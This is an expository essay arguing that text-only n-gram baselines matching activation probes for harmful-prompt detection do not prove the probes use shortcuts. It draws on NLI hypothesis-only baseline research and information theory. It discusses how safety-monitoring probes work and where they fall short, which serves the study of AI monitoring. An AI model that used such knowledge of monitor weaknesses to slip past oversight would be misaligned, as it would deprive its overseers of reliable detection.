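# Why text-only baseline parity does not show that an activation probe uses shortcuts

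## Activation probes, text classifiers and the argument from equal scores

An activation probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts a property of a text from a language model's internal states as it processes the text. Training the probe does not change the model. Researchers first used probes to find out which properties of an input a simple classifier can recover from which layer of a network. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how others then adapted probes for safety monitoring. A probe on a deployed model can flag a high-stakes conversation or a deceptive reply, and it needs little extra computation because it reuses internal states that the model computes anyway.

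Researchers also use high probe scores as evidence about the models. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks of harmful content, and concludes that safety-relevant information "already lives in LLM hidden states". F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches with the share of flagged texts that are harmful.

Critics often compare such a probe with a much cruder classifier whose only input is the words of the text. Sometimes this text classifier scores about as well as the probe on the same test set, a result called parity here. Critics then infer that the probe also relies on telltale words and phrases and does not detect harmfulness at all.

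### Building the two classifiers

To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher starts with at least a few hundred prompts, each labeled "harmful" or "harmless", and runs them through the language model. The model splits each prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers that each modify it. This vector is called a hidden state, and in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, it has 4,096 numbers. The researcher chooses one layer and one token and records the hidden state there.

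Probes usually read the hidden state of the last token in the prompt. In these models, a token's hidden state can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can draw on the whole prompt. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, adds that the model has generated nothing at that point, so its own answer cannot contaminate the measurement. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, instead averages the hidden states of the last eight tokens.

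What remains is ordinary statistics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the general form of a linear probe, which for a two-way label comes to

prediction = *g*(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the hidden state, *w* a list of weights with one entry for each number in *h*, *b* an offset, and *g* a function that turns the sum into a prediction. Logistic regression picks *w* and *b* so that the sum yields good probability estimates on the training prompts. A support vector machine (SVM) picks them so that the boundary between the two classes has as wide a margin as possible. Both procedures produce a single direction in the space of hidden states and a cut-off along it. If such a probe does well on new prompts, the label is decodable from the hidden states. Whether the model makes any use of that information when it composes its answer is a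 separate matter, as the survey stresses, because a hidden state can contain information that no later computation draws on.

The text classifier starts from the same labelled prompts and needs no language model. The researcher counts n-grams, which are single words (unigrams), pairs of adjacent words (bigrams) or triples (trigrams). A Naive Bayes classifier estimates from the training prompts how frequent each n-gram is among harmful and among harmless prompts, and then adds up the evidence as if the n-grams occurred independently of one another:

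log-odds of "harmful" = log [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] + Σ count(*t*) × log [P(*t* given harmful) / P(*t* given harmless)],

with the sum running over all n-grams *t* in the prompt. An alternative is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which shrinks the counts of words that occur in most prompts and boosts those of rare words. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word. Tsatsos remarks that this is the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, with word counts in place of activations. A unigram classifier of either sort ignores word order entirely, and "dog bites man" gets the same score as "man bites dog".

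### Scores, cues and concepts

Accuracy is the share of test prompts that a classifier labels correctly. It depends on the threshold above which a score counts as "harmful", and on the mix of classes. If nine prompts in ten are harmless, a classifier that always answers "harmless" is 90% accurate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often just AUC), doesn't depend on the threshold or the class mix. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

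Both measures reduce a classifier's behaviour on hundreds of prompts to one number, so they can leave out a lot. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) mentions a deployed safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that catches only 30% of harmful prompts when its threshold is set to keep the false alarm rate at 1%. Two classifiers with the same AUROC may therefore differ a lot in which prompts they get right.

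XSTest, a test suite that puts alarming words into harmless prompts, includes the questions "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" The second is a programmer's question about stopping a program. The label is meant to mark harmfulness, which is the concept in this example. A surface cue is a feature of wording or format that predicts the label in a dataset without being what the label is about. The word "kill" is a surface cue in any dataset where it appears mostly in harmful prompts. A classifier that depends on the word instead of on harmfulness takes a shortcut. It may score perfectly on such a dataset, but it will wrongly flag the Python question.

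Either the probe or the model it reads could be using a shortcut, and finding one in the probe does not prove that the model uses it too. For example, the probe might depend on a direction in the hidden states that tracks the word "kill", while the model still answers correctly when asked directly which of the two questions is dangerous.

### The comparison by Wang and colleagues

In Research Study 1 of *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for probes that detect malicious prompts. They used seven collections of malicious prompts, including AdvBench, HarmBench and BeaverTailsEval. The benign prompts came from two collections of everyday instructions (Alpaca and Dolly) and two of factual questions (SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions). They sampled 500 prompts from any collection that had more. Each run combined one malicious and one benign collection and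 held back 20% of the prompts for testing. The test was therefore in-distribution, meaning that the test prompts came from the same two collections as the training prompts.

The probes were SVMs trained on the last token's hidden state in the last layer. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained Naive Bayes text classifiers on unigrams, bigrams and trigrams, left out n-grams that occurred in only one prompt, and used the same data splits as for the probes. The probes exceeded 98% accuracy on every combination of model and datasets. Naive Bayes on unigrams and bigrams scored between 0.84 and 1.00, and above 0.95 on most combinations.

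Wang and colleagues conclude that the result suggests probes "may rely on surface-level patterns rather than semantic understanding". Just before that, they write a little more strongly that both kinds of classifier "appear to rely on easily identifiable surface patterns". This is true of Naive Bayes by construction, since it has nothing else to rely on, but whether it is true of the probe is the question at issue.

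"Comparable" also covers a fairly wide range of differences here. The probe scored at least 14 points higher than Naive Bayes when Naive Bayes scored 0.84. The gap between 0.95 and 98% is small, but on a test set of 200 prompts (a fifth of two collections of 500) it is the difference between ten errors and four. Scores this close to the ceiling leave little room for any classifier to outperform the others.

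Text classifiers can match probes in large part because of the datasets. A list of criminal requests and a list of trivia questions differ in topic and phrasing, so a classifier that uses word counts can easily tell them apart. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF with logistic regression reaches an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak data, and attributes this to distinctive vocabulary such as slurs and injection patterns. On sentiment data, where negation can reverse a word's meaning, as in "not bad", the same baseline reached only 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a probe-based method.

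Text classifiers do not generally match safety probes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the best word-statistics classifier did clearly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets. Tsatsos trained probes and text classifiers on XSTest. On held-out XSTest prompts, the best text classifier had an AUROC of 0.728, and the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's lead was 0.18 on XSTest but only 0.03 on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, although both classifiers were still trained on XSTest. Changing the test set does not change a trained probe's weights, so a lead that varies with the test set cannot directly measure what the probe uses.

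### The argument step by step

Spelled out, the argument from parity to a shortcut has five steps.

1. The text classifier has only n-grams as input, so its score comes entirely from surface cues.
2. On the same test set, the text classifier scores about as well as the probe.
3. Surface cues therefore suffice to predict the label about as well as the probe does.
4. Where surface cues suffice to predict the label that well, a probe with that score uses them.
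5. The probe therefore relies on surface cues in place of the concept.

Step 2 is a measurement. Step 1 is close to a definition, although words are often part of what makes a request harmful. In "How to make a bomb", the word "bomb" may give away the label in the dataset, but it also names the thing that makes the request dangerous. If we assume that every n-gram is only a surface cue, Step 3 follows, and it is a statement about the dataset. Step 4 is the one that needs defending, because it moves from a claim about the dataset, that the words suffice to predict the label, to a claim about the probe, that it uses those words.

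Suppose a dataset has 100 harmful prompts that all contain "kill" and 100 harmless prompts that never do. One probe tracks the word, and another tracks whether the writer wants to hurt somebody. Both label all 200 prompts correctly, and so does a Naive Bayes text classifier. Someone who sees only these scores cannot tell whether a given probe tracks the word, the intent or any mixture of the two.

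Wang and colleagues state the bridging premise as a conditional, writing that if probes captured harmfulness, "they should significantly outperform simple statistical methods". This is false when the simple method already scores close to the maximum. A flawless detector of harmfulness could not outperform a Naive Bayes classifier with an accuracy of 1.00, because it would also score 1.00. On the combinations where Naive Bayes fell to 0.84, the probes did outperform it by a wide margin, which by the same conditional should count as evidence that they capture harmfulness.

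Step 4 has a reasonable defence based on how probes are trained. Logistic regression or an SVM will put weight on whatever separates the training labels, whether or not that is harmfulness. If the presence of "kill" leaves a strong trace in the hidden states, the fitted direction may well depend on that trace. But this defence holds only if the hidden states carry the cue in a form a linear classifier can use, and if fitting gives the cue more weight than the concept when both are available. Both conditions may hold for a given probe, but a text classifier cannot establish either, because it is trained and tested on text rather than hidden states.

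### A strong and a weak conclusion

Two different conclusions go by the name of "the baseline matched the probe". The strong conclusion is that the probe uses a shortcut. The weak conclusion is that the probe's score on this test set is no evidence that the probe tracks the concept. Parity near the ceiling gives good support to the weak one, and a line of probability theory shows why it gives none to the strong one. Compare the hypothesis that the probe tracks the concept with the hypothesis that it uses a shortcut:

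odds after seeing the score = odds before × P(score, given concept) / P(score, given shortcut).

If surface cues predict the label about as well as the concept does, a high score is about equally likely on both hypotheses, so the ratio of the two likelihoods is close to one and the odds barely change. The probe's 98% is therefore little evidence that it detects harmfulness or that it relies on a shortcut. Confidence that the probe is a keyword detector has to rest on other grounds.

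Much of the current literature draws only the weak conclusion. Kazei counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats prompt-only baselines by more than the noise between test folds. He subtracts the accuracy of the best of four such baselines from the probe's accuracy. The difference is 16.3 percentage points for predicting whether Gemma 2 2B, a small model, will refuse a question or answer it wrongly, and 2.4 points for predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B will answer correctly. Because the Qwen difference is within the noise, Kazei concludes that the hidden state contributes little there, but he does not conclude that the probe took a shortcut.

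*Why2Speak* (2026) similarly uses a TF-IDF baseline to avoid mistaking predictable features of the prompt for a decision the model has already made. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) compares a probe on a safety classifier's internal states with n-gram features, and says the evidence for reading those internal states "would be gone" if the two had performed equally. In every comparison, the n-gram features caught at least 21.6 points fewer of the unsafe items that the classifier missed than the probe did. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, cite Wang and colleagues and decline to claim that their probes read "ground-truth harmfulness".

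Wang and colleagues believe the strong conclusion, but they do not base it on parity. They began to suspect it earlier, when their probes did badly on datasets from other sources, and after Research Study 1 they tested the probes on prompts with the harmful content replaced and on paraphrases of those prompts. In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, they credit "controlled experiments" with confirming their hypothesis. They also fault the probes, not the models. When they asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of them, depending on model and dataset. An objection to the parity argument therefore does not affect their other experiments. It applies to anyone who cites the n-gram result alone as proof of a shortcut.

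Step 4 is appealing partly because it has a precedent in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers in that field exposed flawed datasets with hypothesis-only baselines, classifiers that receive only one of the two sentences. Tsatsos traces the text-only baseline for probes to that work and describes its logic as checking how well a classifier does "from a part that should not suffice".

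## What a hypothesis-only baseline proves in natural language inference

Each example in natural language inference (NLI) consists of two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, the label is entailment. If it is definitely false, the label is contradiction, and if it might be true, the label is neutral. The annotation guidelines for the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) illustrate the labels with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and three hypotheses:

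- entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

SNLI contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. Its creators took the premises from Flickr photo captions, showed each caption to crowd workers and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. A later dataset, MultiNLI, extended the method to fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres. Many researchers expected that a model could do well on this task only if it understood both sentences and how they relate.

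### Deleting the premise

To build a hypothesis-only baseline, a researcher deletes the premises from the training and test sets, trains a classifier from scratch on the remaining hypotheses and their labels, and measures its accuracy on the test hypotheses. The researcher then compares that accuracy with the majority-class baseline, which gives every example the most common label. The three labels are about equally common in SNLI, so the majority-class baseline is right only 34.3% of the time.

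Any text classifier can serve as the baseline, and researchers still use the method. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses ELECTRA, a pretrained language model, which turns the hypothesis, without the premise, into a vector *z*. A final layer of the same form as a linear probe then turns *z* into probabilities for the three labels.

Two groups made the hypothesis-only baseline well known in 2018. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) used fastText, a simple classifier based on unigrams and bigrams. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly without the premises. On MultiNLI, it reached 53.9% for genres that also occur in the training set and 52.3% for new genres. Always guessing the most common label would get about 35% on either. Logistic regression on n-grams and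 a small neural network gave similar results.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural sentence encoder on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. It beat the majority-class baseline on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0%. It matched that baseline exactly on the other four.

### The words that give the label away

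Gururangan and colleagues then looked for the cues. They ranked words by pointwise mutual information,

PMI(word, label) = log [P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label))],

which is high when a word occurs with a label more often than it would if the two were independent. In SNLI and MultiNLI, "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" point to contradiction. So does "sleeping" in SNLI, because a sleeping person is not doing whatever the caption describes. "Cat" also points to contradiction, probably because the photos show many dogs.

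Entailed hypotheses tend to use general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" where the premise has "dog", "guitar" or "beach". Neutral hypotheses add a detail the premise leaves open, often an adjective or a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". Neutral hypotheses also tend to be longer, and half the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts and attribute them to habits that crowd workers adopt to write quickly. The guidelines may have encouraged some of these habits, because the example about the dogs contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause.

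Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each word appeared with a given label. "Nobody" occurred in 52 of the SNLI hypotheses they analysed, all of them contradictions. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. But Gururangan and colleagues note that even the most predictive words are not very frequent, so a score of 67% must come from many different habits.

Replacing the crowd workers with a language model does not remove the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on SNLI hypotheses did even better on hypotheses written by GPT-4. Naive Bayes on single words reached 0.82 accuracy, and BERT, a pretrained language model, reached 0.88. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found that language models also embellish by adding words for emotions and intentions, such as "enjoying"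 and "trying", or for relationships, such as "friends" and "couple".

### From the score to the dataset

An NLI label describes the relation between a premise and a hypothesis, so the same hypothesis can get a different label when the premise changes. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts a premise about dogs running through a field, but a premise about a dog and a cat on a sofa would entail it, and a premise about a family at dinner would neither entail nor contradict it.

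The step from a high hypothesis-only score to a conclusion about the dataset is therefore short, and a little probability theory makes it exact. With *h* for the hypothesis and *l* for the label, the highest accuracy that any classifier can reach without the premise is

best accuracy = Σ P(*h*) × max P(*l* given *h*),

where the sum runs over all hypotheses and the maximum over the three labels. If labels and hypotheses are independent, P(*l* given *h*) is the same for every hypothesis, and the best accuracy is simply the share of the most common label. A classifier that beats the majority class on new examples by more than sampling noise thus proves that the hypotheses carry information about the labels. The proof needs no assumption about how the classifier works.

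Whether this information is a defect depends on what it is. One of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, SPR, has hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". Anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can label these without a premise. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on SPR, compared with 65.4% for the majority class and 80.6% for the best published model that used both sentences. Poliak and colleagues treat such real-world regularities as a different category of bias, because a model that uses them is not strictly wrong about language. In another dataset, FN+, the model seems to have used whether the hypothesis was grammatical. In a sample of its correct answers, 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with only 20% of the others, because the method that generated the false hypotheses often made them ungrammatical.

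### Three claims

People who cite a hypothesis-only result may be making any of three claims, and the argument from parity between probes and text classifiers depends on distinguishing those claims.

1. The dataset contains a cue, which means that the hypotheses alone carry information about the labels.
2. Possible use: a model could reach the baseline's accuracy by means of the cue, without the premise.
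3. Actual use: a particular model that was trained on both sentences does get its answers from the cue.

The baseline's success shows that the hypotheses contain a cue to the label and that a model can learn to use it. A full-input model, which receives both premise and hypothesis, could learn to use the same cue and ignore the premise.

A strong hypothesis-only baseline does not show that a full-input model relies on cues in the hypothesis, because nobody runs the full-input model when computing the baseline. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, point out that the classifier trained on hypotheses is "a different model". Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare training a model to teaching a person a task with examples that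 allow cheating. If the teacher withholds part of each example, the person has to cheat to get the answers right, but with complete examples the same person may learn to do the task properly.

Much of the literature nevertheless treated evidence that a dataset contains exploitable correlations as evidence that models use them. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020), a survey of 69 papers, says that above-chance performance of partial-input baselines suggests that models learn to exploit the correlations. The survey also cites direct evidence of use from running some of the models themselves, whose accuracy fell sharply on versions of the test data without the correlations.

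### Easy and hard examples

Besides the hypothesis-only baseline, Gururangan and colleagues tested three of the best full-input models of the time. They divided each test set into an "easy" part, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypotheses alone, and a "hard" part, which it had labelled incorrectly. On SNLI, the full-input models scored 92.4% to 93.4% on the easy part and 69.4% to 72.7% on the hard part. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts".

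The gap of about 20 points fits that conclusion but does not establish it. FastText scores 0% on the hard part by construction, and a model that had learned only the same cues would score close to 0% too. The full-input models got about 70% of these examples right, so they had learned much more. The easy examples may also be easier for legitimate reasons. Gururangan and colleagues mention that "animal" is a more general term for "dog", so a model that knows this can use a premise about dogs to label "There are animals outdoors" correctly, and the example will still count as easy.

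Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) object similarly in *Don't Learn, Ground* that a model may use an informative premise even when the hypothesis alone would be enough. They therefore replaced every premise with "Something is happening." A model that depends on the premise should then answer "neutral" nearly every time and match the original label in about a third of cases. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on NLI data, matched it in 51.4% of the easy examples and 28.1% of the hard ones.

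Ignatev and colleagues read the difference of 23.3 points as a measure of how often the model predicts from the hypothesis alone. The difference shows that RoBERTa predicts from the hypothesis when the premise is empty. With the real premises, however, RoBERTa labelled 98.9% of the easy examples correctly, so on nearly half of them its correct answers depended on something in the premise. For the rest, the test does not show whether RoBERTa also relies on the hypothesis alone when it has the real premise.

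### Editing the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger tested more directly what a model actually uses. A version of RoBERTa that they trained on only the hypotheses in SNLI scored 0.70, and a version trained on both premises and hypotheses scored 0.91. The 21-point gain can hardly come from cues in the hypothesis, so the full-input model must use the premise for some examples. The scores don't show which of the two sentences it uses on the examples that the hypothesis-only version also gets right.

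To find out, they chose test examples that seemed especially likely to contain artifacts, because either the hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words classifier had labelled them correctly. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, the girl is walking an ox in a green field, so the hypothesis contradicts it. In the new premise, the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that relies only on the hypothesis must give the same answer both times, so it will get the new example wrong if it got the original right.

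The finished set has 600 examples. Half come from SNLI, with 50 for each of the six possible changes from one label to another. The other half come from δ-SNLI, a dataset in which a third sentence, the update, makes a neutral hypothesis more or less likely. If a man is sitting in a dim restaurant, the update "He is browsing a menu" makes it less likely that he is eating. For δ-SNLI, the counterpart of the hypothesis-only baseline sees only the update. It scored 0.65, while the full-input model scored 0.82. One of the two researchers edited the examples, and the other labelled them without seeing the intended answer. Their agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 for SNLI and 0.76 for δ-SNLI (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

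On the edited SNLI examples, the full-input model was right in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six label changes. It did best on contradictions changed to entailments. On the sixth change, from neutral to entailment, it was right in only 42% of cases and often still predicted "neutral". On δ-SNLI it scored 76% in one direction and 75% in the other. A bag-of-words classifier that saw all the sentences scored only 16% on the SNLI half and 24.3% on the δ-SNLI half, so the edits had not simply added new words that gave away the label.

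These numbers show that this model did not ignore the premise, but not that it was free of shortcuts. A cue for "neutral", such as an added purpose, may well have kept some answers from changing, which would fit the 42%. Srikanth and Rudinger attribute a group of confident errors on δ-SNLI to strong artifacts other than single words. Their paper's title makes a stronger claim than its conclusion, where they write that the models overcome artifacts "in many, but not all, cases" and describe partial-input baselines as "agnostic warning signs".

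### Swapping premises at random

Srikanth and Rudinger tested one small model, with 125 million parameters, and edited every example by hand. Elazar and colleagues replied with an automatic test that they could run on more models and tasks. They took examples that a model had labeled "entailment" or "contradiction", replaced each premise with one from another random example, and measured the share of answers that changed, which they call the model's attentiveness. Two unrelated sentences should normally be labeled "neutral", so a model that still predicts "entailment" or "contradiction" after the swap has probably taken its answer from the hypothesis.

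Attentiveness varied widely between datasets. On RTE, a small NLI dataset, it was between 97% and 100% for every model that had learned the task. On MultiNLI it ranged from 46.9% to 81.8%, so even the most attentive of the twelve models kept its answer after almost one swap in five. Elazar and colleagues conclude that full-input models may rely on the hypothesis, depending on the data and the model.

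A strong partial-input baseline did not reliably predict low attentiveness. On SQuAD2.0, where models must find the answer to a question in a passage, a question-only baseline reached up to 98.5%. This baseline received the question and an unrelated passage with the answer inserted at a random point. When Elazar and colleagues swapped part of the input, the full-input models still changed their answers in at least 97.6% of cases.

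The same pattern appears within a single dataset, MultiNLI. From the hypotheses alone, a base-size T5-v1.1 reached 56.4% accuracy and a base-size Flan-T5 reached 57.6%. After training on both sentences, T5-v1.1 had an attentiveness of 46.9% and Flan-T5 had 81.8%. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the baseline scores. The full-input accuracies do give some indication of it, since adding the premise raised T5-v1.1 only to 60.9% but raised Flan-T5 to 86.1%.

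But accuracy can also stay the same when attentiveness changes. Elazar and colleagues trained a larger T5 model on MultiNLI a second time, adding examples that paired hypotheses with random premises and had the label "neutral". Attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, but accuracy was 89.3% both times on the ordinary test set, whose cues had not changed. GPT-3 even became less attentive as it became more accurate. With nine examples in its prompt instead of none, its accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 53.7% to 77.4%, while its attentiveness fell from 92.9% to 62.0%.

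The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Elazar and colleagues did not test SNLI, the dataset on which Srikanth and Rudinger based their conclusion, because many of its captions could describe the same person. In a check of 50 random pairs, "neutral" was the right label for only 70%. On MultiNLI, the base version of RoBERTa changed its answer after 73.4% of the swaps. The same model averaged about 73% accuracy across the six changes in Srikanth and Rudinger's edited SNLI examples. The two figures measure different things, but in both studies the model usually responded to the premise and quite often did not.

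These numbers describe models from 2023 or earlier, most of them far smaller than the language models that researchers now probe, so they don't show how much current models rely on artifacts. But a hypothesis-only baseline is a classifier trained separately from the model, so for a model of any age, it can't show whether the model actually uses artifacts or merely could.

### When the baseline fails

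It is also easy to read too much into a low hypothesis-only score. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model can have high attentiveness without sound inference, because it could answer "entailment" whenever the two sentences share many words. Such a model would pass the swapping test almost perfectly, since random sentences have few words in common. This shortcut requires both sentences, so a hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect it.

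SNLI contains a cue of this kind. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Ignatev and colleagues tested whether RoBERTa relies on this cue, using premises such as "The girl who greets the dog laughs." This premise entails "The girl laughs" but not "The dog laughs", although it contains every word of both. RoBERTa was right in 65.5% of these cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

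Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed an extreme case. They put one code word into the premise (A, C or E) and another into the hypothesis (B, D or F), and let the combination determine the label:

| Premise code | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
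| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once. If the dataset consists of just these nine combinations, neither the premise code nor the hypothesis code alone gives any information about the label, so both partial-input baselines score one third. A model that receives both codes can look up the answer and score 100% with no understanding of English. The dataset therefore passes both baseline tests even though artifacts alone determine its labels.

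Feng and colleagues found a milder version in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only BERT classifier scored 70.1%. Adding one word from the premise, its last noun, raised accuracy to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. In one of them, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera". A human would not see a contradiction between the two, but children near a camera in the training data are usually smiling.

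The baseline can also fail because the classifier is too weak. In DPR, another of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, the hypothesis repeats the premise with the pronoun filled in, so it contains practically everything the premise does. For example, most readers would reject the hypothesis "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves" without seeing the premise. The hypothesis-only model did not learn to use this information from about 3,400 examples, and it scored 49.95%, the same as the majority class.

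### Partial inputs and more capable models

Word-count classifiers can succeed on a partial input only by using regularities in the words. More capable models can succeed in other ways, so it is harder to infer from their success that they might even be using a shortcut. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve language models only the answer options of multiple-choice questions. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 chose the right answer to 55.7% of the questions in ARC, a collection of school science questions.

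Balepur and colleagues then examined the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. Some of it was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked the "messiest". More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options or tried to work out the question. On ARC, when a model guessed the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question's meaning in 83% of cases, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) earlier reported a match in 42% of 43 successful cases for a Llama model. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues treat it as soft evidence, although it passed three standard checks.

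Balepur and colleagues also show how to test a suspected cue in a single question. The question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the choices included a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the choices, picked the car engine on the grounds that it was the only item that did not belong in a kitchen. When they replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model no longer chose correctly.

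## Why a text classifier is not a partial-input baseline for a probe

A hypothesis-only baseline is informative because the label depends on the premise, which the classifier is not given. A text classifier for harmful prompts, by contrast, gets the whole prompt, which is all that the language model gets, and a careful person could label most prompts correctly from the same words. Tsatsos's phrase "a part that should not suffice" does not fit this case, because the full text of a prompt should be enough to label it.

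### Same input, different functions

Researchers restrict the family of functions that a text classifier can learn. Naive Bayes on unigrams, for example, adds up one fixed weight per word. It can give "Python" a weight that offsets "kill" and so label the question about the Python process correctly, but the same weight makes a request for Python malware look safer. A linear probe also computes only a weighted sum, but it sums the numbers in a hidden state, which the language model has computed from the prompt in many nonlinear steps. The model and the probe together are therefore also a text classifier.

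Comparing a probe with a text classifier thus keeps the text the same and changes the function. A hypothesis-only comparison can change only the input, as when Srikanth and Rudinger trained RoBERTa with and without the premises.

In NLI, even an unlimited classifier cannot beat the majority class from uninformative hypotheses, so a high score shows that the hypotheses contain information about the label. But an unlimited classifier should get nearly every prompt right in a perfectly good dataset of harmful and harmless prompts. If a very limited classifier also does well, that shows only that, in that dataset, the label is a simple function of the words, which is Step 3 of the argument from parity.

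A unigram classifier discards word order, but the word counts it keeps nearly always identify the prompt, because two different prompts of a dozen words or more rarely contain exactly the same words. A powerful enough classifier could therefore usually recover the label from the counts. The counts would be a real partial input if the task were to say who got bitten in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", which have the same counts but need different labels.

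### Information and ease of extraction

Information theory makes the point more precise. The mutual information between a prompt *x* and its label *Y* is

I(*x*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* given *x*),

where H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before anyone sees the prompt, and H(*Y* given *x*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the prompts are harmful and the text settles every label, the mutual information is one bit. According to the data processing inequality, no computation on *x* can increase it. For a hidden state *h* that a model computes from *x*, this means

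I(*h*; *Y*) ≤ I(*x*; *Y*).

Anyone with the prompt and a copy of the model can compute the hidden state, so any prediction possible from *h* is also possible from *x*. The inequality holds for every kind of label, as long as *x* includes everything the model received. If a researcher gives the text classifier only the user's message but the model also received a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the hidden state may contain information that the classifier lacks. The same can happen if the hidden states come from several models with different weights, because the text alone then doesn't determine them.

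Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the inequality to probes that predict grammatical properties from BERT. They also showed that the two sides are equal if BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors, because one could then in principle recover the sentence from its vectors. They consider this assumption mild because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, although they ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. If the assumption holds, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence. Under this definition of probing, they call the search for syntax in such vectors "nonsensical", since the answer is known in advance.

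Later work recovered much of the text in practice. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to reconstruct inputs from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The model reconstructed them with high fidelity from one layer's activations for all tokens, and less well from a single token's activations. The poorer result doesn't prove that a single token's activations lack the information, because a better decoder might recover it.

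But a classifier may be able to use information in one form and not in another. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an encrypted document and its decrypted version. Both have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because mutual information doesn't depend on how much computation it takes to break the encryption. A word-count classifier would learn the topic easily from the decrypted text and probably not at all from the encrypted one. Decryption adds no information about the topic, but it performs computation that the classifier can't. A language model can do something similar when it turns a prompt into a hidden state from which a weighted sum can predict the label.

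Hewitt and colleagues accept Pimentel and colleagues' mathematics but reject the conclusion that probing is pointless. They conclude that mutual information is the wrong quantity to estimate and propose measuring usable information, which depends on the family of functions the classifier may use. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because Pimentel and colleagues had already asked for a rigorous account of "ease of extraction".

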